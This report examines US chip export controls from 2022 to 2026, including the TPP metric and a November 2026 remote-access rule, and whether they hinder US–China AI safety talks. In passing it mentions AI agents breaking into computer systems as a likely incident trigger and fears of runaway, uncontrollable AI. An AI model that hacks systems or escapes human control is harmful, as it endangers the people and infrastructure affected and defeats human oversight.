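# Chip export controls as an obstacle and bargaining chip in US–China AI talks

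## What the chip controls restrict and what the AI talks have covered

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them. Since November 2023 leaders and officials of the two countries have also met occasionally to discuss the risks of AI. Both policies concern computing power, because developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run the strongest AI systems. American companies such as Nvidia design the best of those chips, and Washington decides which foreign buyers may have them. This raises the questions of whether the controls keep China from cooperating on AI safety and whether the United States could gain that cooperation by relaxing them. Linkage is the diplomatic term for making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. A bargaining chip is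 something a government acquires or keeps at least partly to trade for a concession.

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to sell or send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. A licence requirement is looser than a ban because BIS can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS can also change how it judges applications without changing the list of controlled goods. It did this in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications for chips of the H200 class, Nvidia's previous generation, to case-by-case review. An administration could therefore offer China substantial concessions without repealing any controls.

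### The rules of 2022 to 2025

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them, and goods for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Until then, the US government had relied heavily on the Entity List, which names foreign firms to which nobody may send specified goods without a licence. Companies not on the list could still buy those goods, so the 2022 rule was broader in that it applied to China as a whole.

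The rule's definition of an advanced chip left a gap because it covered only chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections and much the same processing speed. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed and judged chips by their processing power, either alone or in proportion to their area. Companion rules dealt with chipmaking tools and added companies to the Entity List (National Law Review, 2023). BIS also required a licence to export the chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, so a Chinese company could no longer take delivery through a foreign subsidiary without one. Three years later a dispute began over how much that phrase covers.

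The next gap in the controls was goods made outside the United States. American rules can cover a foreign product if its maker used American technology or equipment, and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this coverage in December 2024 to more chipmaking equipment bound for China. The same rule put controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need and that China has found hard to make. BIS was now trying to slow China's own chip production as well as restrict its access to finished American chips.

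BIS issued two more rules in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. One concerned foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese designer could order an advanced chip from a foreign foundry and describe it as a less advanced one. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and chip packagers to presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the manufacturer can show otherwise.

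The other, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which lawyers call the AI Diffusion Rule, was far more ambitious. It required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for trusted destinations and companies, and added a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the aim as letting countries and firms that accepted security conditions have large clusters of chips while keeping them from everybody else. Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce it, and did not replace it for a year and a half.

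### How the rules measure a chip

BIS compares chips by total processing performance (TPP). The formula is short:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a count of operations alone would depend on which kind the manufacturer advertised. Multiplying by the bit length removes most of that difference. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

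The table applies the formula to three Nvidia chips, using the company's published 16-bit ratings. Nvidia built the H20 to meet earlier US limits on exports to China, and the B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The last column refers ahead to the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips that add up to 12 million TPP |
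|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | about 5,070 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | about 760 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 330 |

The October 2023 rule set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, with a lower tier starting at 2,400 for chips with the H20's performance density. The H20 was 32 points below that lower tier. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and the B200 has fifteen times. Washington has since decided to license sales of both the H20 and the H200 to China. The H200 is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get under licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, so Blackwell chips such as the B200 remain off limits.

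TPP is a theoretical maximum that does not account for memory or how well thousands of chips work together. Both matter a good deal in practice, so two chips with equal TPP can differ in value to a buyer.

### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

All these rules applied to physical chips. A company can also use a chip without owning it, by renting time on it in a data centre in another country, which is known as remote access. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls that guidance widely cited.

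Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, buying far more than the size of their economies would suggest. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) attributes much of this to data centres that served customers in China. Some of the chips were probably also shipped on to China. One company under suspicion is Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

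Days later BIS released a rule on remote access. It took effect on 19 November, the day on which President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement, credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than to the bureau itself, and WilmerHale reads this as a mark of disagreement between departments. (Super intelligence, or SI, has been the administration's official term for AI since September 2026.)

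Under the rule's main provision, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre in the world if it knows or has reason to know that the centre provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in question. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country in the group that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as under a US arms embargo.

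The threshold is roughly 760 H200s (12 million divided by 15,824), or about 95 servers of eight chips each. The technology site TechCrunch put it at about 750, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats that figure. Leading laboratories train their models on tens of thousands of chips, so a Chinese company can still rent enough for modest projects but needs a licence to rent a frontier training cluster from one operator.

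According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that work as a single pool, to prevent operators from staying under the limit by splitting capacity between buildings. It also counts indirect use, such as when a customer in a third country trains models for a Chinese company. Exporters must obtain evidence that the data centre has checked who owns or controls its customers. If the centre cannot or will not supply it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The wording does not seem to stop one Chinese company from renting several hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators.

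The control also applies to chips already installed. If the owner of a foreign data centre later begins to sell more than the permitted amount of computing to Chinese companies, that change needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content to users are exempt, subject to a report to BIS. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, which again leaves the administration room to be lenient.

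A second licence requirement covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which BIS considers to present a higher than normal risk of diversion to China. It applies regardless of who a data centre's customers are or how much computing they use, so a Malaysian operator with no Chinese clients now needs a licence for its chips. A buyer with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. In each case BIS will consider how good the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. The bureau may add more countries, and it has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight notes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved entities.

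The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and gives foundries fewer ways of showing that a chip needs no licence.

Two points in the rule are open to dispute. The first is BIS's claim in the preamble that the phrase "for an entity" in the older control always covered data centres whose exclusive or primary user is a Chinese company, meaning one that uses more than half of the computing. On that reading, some of the rental business of the past three years was illegal at the time, and BIS invites companies to report themselves. The reading is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier guidance. The second is whether BIS had the legal authority to issue the rule. It had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers, and then went ahead without them. A company with enough money at stake could challenge the rule in court.

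### What the two governments have agreed on AI

The talks have a much shorter record.

- Woodside, California, November 2023: President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that government experts from both countries should meet on the risks of advanced AI, according to Watson's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).
- Geneva, 14 May 2024: the experts compared their approaches to AI safety and announced no agreement, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.
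- Lima, November 2024: Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, a precedent that the Czech portal Centrum.cz recalls in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.
- Beijing, May 2026: Trump and Xi agreed to set up boards for trade and investment, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of this meeting and the next.
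- Washington, September 2026: Trump and Xi agreed on a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and on a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- Shenzhen, 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi agreed, in the account that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave to CNBC and Mint carried, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously.

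The American delegation in Geneva came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and the Chinese one from the foreign ministry, several technology and planning agencies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. In 2026 the AI talks moved into the economic channel. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges before the Washington summit as part of trade consultations, and Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng worked out the new dialogue. Bessent's department also wrote the remote-access rule, so the official who would have to offer China looser controls in exchange for safety commitments has just tightened them. That could make an offer from him credible, or make him unwilling to make one.

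The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel agreed in September, and did not define which incidents would justify its use or what each side would disclose, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The two sides also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

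In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. He added that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, suspected that the modest September results were near the limit of what the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. None of the functions Triolo described requires either side to limit its AI development, which may be why the channel was achievable.

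The two governments' accounts of Shenzhen differ. Xi told Trump that the countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua reproduced in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems in its account. Bessent was more definite, but he did not explain what counts as a major military action or how much human involvement the understanding would require. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). These statements express a shared principle, somewhat wider than the nuclear one of 2024, but are not an arms control agreement, and neither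 government has published a text that sets out how the principle would work.

The new dialogue has probably not met in a formal session, or at least neither government has made one public. In the second week of November, Bessent said the work had begun "by establishing a new dialogue" and that he still expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The presidents did discuss AI at their summit in Shenzhen. A generous reader could count that as the exchange due by November, but accounts of the discussion describe no session of experts.

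### The Miami summit and the trade truce

The next occasion is the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi will attend and that the two will meet there, the Russian newspaper AiF reported in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). American planners had the meeting in mind by the summer, when sources cited by Patrick (2026) in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* described the summit as a setting for it. Trump's announcement included no agenda for AI.

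Trade will be a more pressing issue for the two leaders. In October 2025, in Busan, South Korea, they agreed to pause tariffs and export restrictions. They have since extended that truce to 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the Miami meeting and eight days before public comment on the remote-access rule closes. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the rule if the two sides find no solution. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who advises Beijing to negotiate "night and day" before Miami and to hold back its strongest response, new controls on rare earths, because that would destroy the truce. Bessent said on 20 November that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports to China.

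### Four positions on the controls

China's government holds that the United States cannot restrict China's access to chips while asking for its help with AI risks. American opponents of any bargain regard the controls as a national security matter and say they should not be loosened in return for promises about AI safety. Those who favour sales, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, want Chinese companies to keep buying American chips. Trump has given their main reason: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Others would let China have more chips only in return for safety commitments, preferably ones that American inspectors or instruments could check.

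## China's case that AI risk cannot be separated from chip restrictions

The chip controls are by far the largest step either the United States or China has taken on the other's AI. They limit how much of the best computing power Chinese laboratories can buy, while the talks have produced a channel for incidents and some sentences about human control. Beijing starts from this imbalance and argues that a dialogue on AI that excluded the controls would not address what the United States is actually doing to China.

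The origins of the chip controls give China's case some support. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account in the Cairo Review, traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI development by restricting hardware. It also traces them to Washington's enthusiasm for "choke point" technologies, which a rival needs and cannot easily replace. If restricting hardware is a way of governing AI, the controls are already a form of AI governance, written by Washington alone and aimed mainly at China.

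Chinese officials also present the controls as an attack on their country's development. In November 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Washington "unreasonably suppresses the development of China's high-tech industries", according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, a report in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times. The controls already hurt Chinese companies, whereas the danger that American officials most wanted to discuss in 2024, people losing control of an advanced AI system, was still hypothetical.

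Xi himself linked the two subjects in July 2026, when he called for people to keep control of AI everywhere and objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to any country putting its own security above everyone else's. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, quotes these remarks and connects them with American blacklists and export controls. Guo used nearly the same phrase about national security four months later, when he attacked the remote-access rule.

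Distrust of American motives is also a factor. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that Chinese officials regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Before the 2026 talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

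This suspicion is reasonable. China is behind at the frontier, so an agreement to slow down or to cap the strongest models would tend to preserve the American lead, and the United States would be proposing it while already using export controls to protect that lead. American officials are open about wanting to stay ahead. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls for sustained diplomacy on AI risk and also writes that he worked hard in office to maintain the US lead. In an NPR interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in Geneva, told current negotiators to remember that the United States "must lead in all facets of AI".

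Safety talks also involve disclosure, which is awkward for a country under export controls. A Chinese official who explains how his country tests its strongest models reveals something about how strong they are. The US Commerce Department, which writes the controls, took part in the Geneva talks. This would have been a sensible reason for China to say little, though its foreign ministry did not give it as one.

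Chinese officials' published statements support a mild reading of their argument, that the controls damage trust and therefore belong on the agenda of any serious talks on AI. The evidence for a harsher reading, that China will do nothing on safety until Washington loosens the controls, comes from Americans, and most of it concerns a single day of talks in Geneva.

### What happened in Geneva

The day before the meeting of 14 May 2024, the White House announced that the two governments would exchange views on how each understood the risks of advanced AI systems and sought to address them (*Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, 2024). The announced purpose was fairly narrow and did not include export controls.

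Center and Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, led the American side. Their Chinese counterpart was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Geopolitechs, which published the Chinese readout with an English translation, lists the other Chinese participants as the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

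In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. The list of agencies only partly supports his account. A diplomat responsible for relations with the United States led the Chinese side, but four of the six Chinese bodies deal with science, industry, planning or the internet, and the readout does not give the names or qualifications of the people they sent.

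China's Ministry of Commerce, which would later threaten retaliation over the remote-access rule, was not part of the delegation. Beijing would probably have brought the ministry if it had come to negotiate looser controls, so the delegation looks better equipped to complain about the controls than to bargain over them.

The two governments published their accounts the next day, and each used the meeting about shared risks to complain about the other. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported both accounts for the Associated Press in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. The American spokesperson, Adrienne Watson, called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said that the United States had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", without explaining what misuse she meant. The Chinese foreign ministry called the exchange professional and constructive,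 and said that its side had "expressed a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI.

"Pressure" is a mild translation of the Chinese word *daya*. "Suppression" is closer, and Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) translated it that way. The ministry did not name export controls, but *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, concluded that the phrase "clearly refers" to the Commerce Department's efforts to restrict China's access to advanced AI technology.

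Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that the Biden administration was also planning to restrict China's access to the software of the most advanced AI models. The Chinese scholars whom Global Times interviewed after the meeting took this as a sign that American hardliners would not change course. They argued that Washington could not treat AI as a field of strategic competition without harming cooperation.

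### Did China make safety conditional on chips?

Attendees' accounts go further than the readouts. Two years after the meeting, the Los Angeles Times reported that, according to four people who were there, the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. These accounts are good evidence that export controls took up a substantial part of the meeting, but they do not establish that China offered or refused anything in exchange.

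*Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), a South China Morning Post report republished by The Korea Times, cites unnamed former Biden administration officials as saying that the Chinese side explicitly tied progress on AI safety to unwinding the controls.

Officials who have spoken on the record describe the meeting differently. Center told NPR that the Chinese side had decided to "play for geopolitical advantage", but he did not mention export controls. Sullivan, who oversaw the policy from the White House but did not lead the delegation, wrote that Geneva produced no significant results, though the two sides did identify critical areas of risk that needed more work. He did not mention a demand about chips either. Former officials may have diplomatic reasons for omitting such a demand, and the Chinese side may have made it clear without stating it as a condition.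 Still, China's complaint about export controls is much better documented than any condition it set.

If Chinese negotiators did set a condition, Beijing did not hold to it six months later in Lima, where Xi accepted the statement on human control of nuclear weapons while the chip controls were still in force. The statement took more than a year to negotiate, but Sullivan attributes the difficulty to causes other than chips. He writes that Chinese officials are generally sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that agreeing would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

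### The complaint outside Geneva

Beyond Geneva, Beijing regularly called for the removal of the controls in talks with Washington after October 2022, and Xi often raised them with Biden in person, according to Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted in The Korea Times.

China has also pressed the point through its plans for global governance. In Geneva its delegates argued that the United Nations should take the leading role in governing AI, which Keaten and Chan observed could sideline the United States. By 2026 Beijing was proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization and backing two initiatives at the UN. Such a forum would suit China's case because most countries do not make advanced chips and have reason to dislike Washington's licensing of them. The remote-access rule, with its special requirements for five countries, probably makes a few more countries sympathetic to China.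 Guo's complaint that the United States was interfering in China's trade "with other countries" seems partly addressed to such countries.

The tone was still hostile in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. When the United States accused China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, Beijing replied that Washington wanted to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). But at a defence conference in Beijing that week, the former ambassador Cui Tiankai said that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. In the remarks the agency quoted, he did not make dialogue conditional on a change in the chip controls.

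### Silence at the summits

China then left the complaint out of its summit statements. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the Chinese foreign ministry announced eight results, including the dialogue on AI risks, but did not mention export controls or its usual grievance about technology restrictions. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls also had not come up when Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI in New York on the Sunday before the summit. Chan found this "especially strange" because Xi had raised the controls with Biden so often.

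The US Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule on November 16, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry responded the next day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carries the ministry's statement, in which it accused Washington of abusing export controls and departing from the consensus between the two presidents. The ministry asked for consultation and said China would take unspecified countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way".

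Two days later, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and raised AI as a shared safety problem, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout did not mention chips, as the Singapore broadcaster CNA noted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The closest it came was Xi's remark that disagreements the two sides could not resolve immediately "should be managed constructively", which NDTV took as a veiled reference to the new curbs.

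A government's readout of a meeting records what it wants the public to know, so a topic's absence is only weak evidence that it was not discussed. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought that Beijing had probably sought assurances in September about future controls. He also thought that neither government would acknowledge progress on the subject, because powerful groups that want tighter controls in Washington and self-reliance in Beijing would attack any apparent concession. Greer said that the American side had taken national security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks, which is compatible with China having asked about them.

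Even so, Beijing chose to publish the complaint in 2024 and chose not to after the summits of September and November 2026. Chan attributes the change to confidence. He argues that the controls may have surprised Beijing in 2022, but that China has since made real progress on a domestic supply chain for advanced chips and minds the existing restrictions less. This probably explains why Chinese leaders could keep quiet. It explains less well why the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in November because Chinese companies might lose the ability to rent American chips in Malaysia. A government that no longer needed those chips would have little reason to make that threat.

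The evidence better fits the explanation that China was protecting the trade truce. Triolo said in September that Chinese officials would treat any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement and retaliate strongly by extending their own controls on rare earths and the equipment for producing them. When the new control came, both ministries described it as a breach. Guo said that it ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In 2024 the foreign ministry had objected to American restrictions on AI in general, whereas the objection in 2026 was to an additional restriction that upset an existing arrangement.

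The truce also gives Beijing a reason to protest through its ministries without criticizing Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, the economist who urged Beijing to negotiate before Miami, told NDTV that Chinese officials blamed the latest curbs on divisions within the Trump administration, which made their relationship with Trump more valuable. Chen Hong of East China Normal University similarly called the rule hasty in Global Times and blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". Officials who believe this have little to gain by publicly confronting Trump over a rule they hope he will soften.

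There may also have been a simpler motive. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy.

It is also possible that China has simply moved its complaint from the AI safety forum to the trade channel. The Commerce Ministry's leading role in November supports this. But the foreign ministry, which had led the delegation in Geneva, protested on the same day. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi also said that the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI, presumably referring in part to the controls. The two channels are also no longer separate, since Bessent and He negotiate on both trade and AI.

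The truce therefore seems to explain most of the change, with confidence in domestic chips making restraint easier. If so, China's immediate demand has shrunk. In the Biden years it wanted the controls removed, while in late 2026 its public anger is about new ones. An American promise to add no more controls might matter more to Beijing than it would have in 2024, and would be a smaller concession for Washington than repealing one.

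### Whether the complaint was an excuse

Some of the Americans involved believe that China never had much intention of discussing safety. Center called the Chinese delegates professional and courteous but said that they "chose not to take the AI risk seriously" and followed their "standard diplomatic playbook". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and also went to Geneva, doubts that China was ever as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as its officials claimed. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists watch American laboratories closely and that several have complained openly that they lack the computing power to keep up. The newspaper describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by pleading that it is behind. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity negotiations with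 the Obama administration as cases where Washington came to regret the terms.

China's later conduct strengthens this objection. Most of the controls that supposedly obstructed talks in 2024 were still in place in September 2026, yet China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. The controls may have damaged trust, but they did not make talks on AI safety impossible.

But China may have been acting in good faith at Geneva. Sullivan thinks that Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi sincerely believed the technology required some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans did. Chinese policy focused on using AI in industry, so warnings about the extreme risks of frontier systems seemed "a bit abstract" to officials in Beijing. A government that considers a danger remote and a restriction immediate will want to talk about the restriction, and its grievance may be sincere.

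Chinese concern about the dangers of AI appears to have grown since then. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. The research group Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. In September 2026 China's spy chief published a warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, and an American official said the warning reflected private thinking in Xi's government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

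These signs are uneven. Concordia also found that only five of China's ten leading model developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. In the same week as the spy chief's article, a foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the American debate about AI safety by accusing Washington of "fearmongering". The party's concern about threats to its control also differs somewhat from American researchers' concerns, although a system that nobody can control would worry both.

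The most plausible reading is that China's grievance over chip controls is real, and that how hard Beijing presses it depends on what else is at stake. China had little to lose from a fruitless meeting in Geneva, because its leaders were in no hurry to address AI risk. By late 2026 they had a truce to protect and more reason to worry about AI, and they stopped mentioning chips in their summit statements. If so, Beijing's claim that AI risk and chip restrictions are inseparable is too strong, but the controls still make safety talks more fragile, because China can revive the complaint whenever it has less to lose.

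Several Western analysts want to keep talks on AI risk separate from chip restrictions. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, with technical experts alongside senior officials and export controls off the agenda. The Bloomberg column also argues for insulating the talks from the economic contest. RSIS was more doubtful in 2024, arguing that nobody can fully separate a dialogue on AI from the rest of the relationship. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the hardware dispute could affect the new dialogue's first discussion of safety. Chinese delegates have a strong reason to hold back while the truce lasts, but they will have much less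 reason to do so if it lapses on 10 January.

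## The American case that security controls are not for negotiation

Beijing has complained about the chip controls to two American administrations, and officials in both have given much the same answer, that the controls protect national security and so the United States decides on them alone. In April 2026 an interviewer asked Trade Representative Jamieson Greer whether the controls would be on the table when Trump visited Beijing. Semafor's *Greer* (2026) quotes him as answering "No" and adding that the Chinese "always raise these things", but that the controls were "something that we decide as a government".

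### From the largest possible lead to "crown jewels"

*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) set out the reasoning three weeks before the first chip rule. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For advanced processors and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

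This change left much less room for bargaining. Under a sliding scale, older chips become safe to export as American technology advances, so Washington always has something to offer. But if it wants the largest possible lead, it can't sell China any useful chip without giving up part of that lead.

Another passage in the speech fits less well with a refusal to negotiate. Sullivan said that technology restrictions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as serve as a preventive tool. Governments often use penalties to change another government's behaviour, which works only if they are willing to lift the penalties when the behaviour changes. Sullivan did not draw this conclusion; he was interested in weakening an adversary's forces, which does not require a bargain.

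Seven months later, Sullivan (2023) described the policy more modestly in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*. He called it "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. He said the controls would remain "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance" and denied Beijing's charge that they were a "technology blockade".

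The "small yard" policy of restricting only a few technologies was difficult to combine with the goal of keeping the largest possible lead. AI chips are general-purpose goods, and a government pursuing that goal will keep finding new things to restrict. BIS has since added memory, foundry services and rented computing to its controls.

US officials applied the policy to AI safety in May 2024, when they briefed reporters before the Geneva talks. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), the fullest account of the briefing, quotes one official as saying, "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation." The official added that a channel on AI risk was still worth opening. Officials also ruled out joint research, and Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) reported that they did not expect a joint statement.

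Washington had reasons to hold the talks anyway. In *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, Han quotes a second official as saying that the United States would be more credible with much of the world on AI if it were "seen as engaging seriously" with China on safety. It could gain that credibility just by attending. The White House readout afterwards described open lines of communication on AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition". Sullivan later summed up the approach on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition". He thought this approach could survive even the arrival of very powerful AI.

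The Trump administration adopted the same position. After trade talks with China in London in June 2025, Greer said the United States had made no concessions on AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative*. During Xi's visit in September 2026, he declared security controls "off the table" and called the best American chips "crown jewels" and "the way we stay ahead in the race for superintelligence", according to Reuters' *Details on our trade talks with China to come Monday* (2026).

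Greer excluded from negotiation only the export controls "that are national security issues", as The Korea Times quoted him, which implies that some controls are not. The Busan truce had already paused some export restrictions along with tariffs. The administration decides which controls count as security measures, so it can make a control negotiable by describing it differently.

### Refusing to discuss, to link or to relax

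An American official who calls the controls non-negotiable may mean that the United States will not discuss them with China at all, that it will discuss them but not change them in response to anything China does on other issues, or that it will not relax them for any reason. Officials and lawmakers have held these positions in different combinations.

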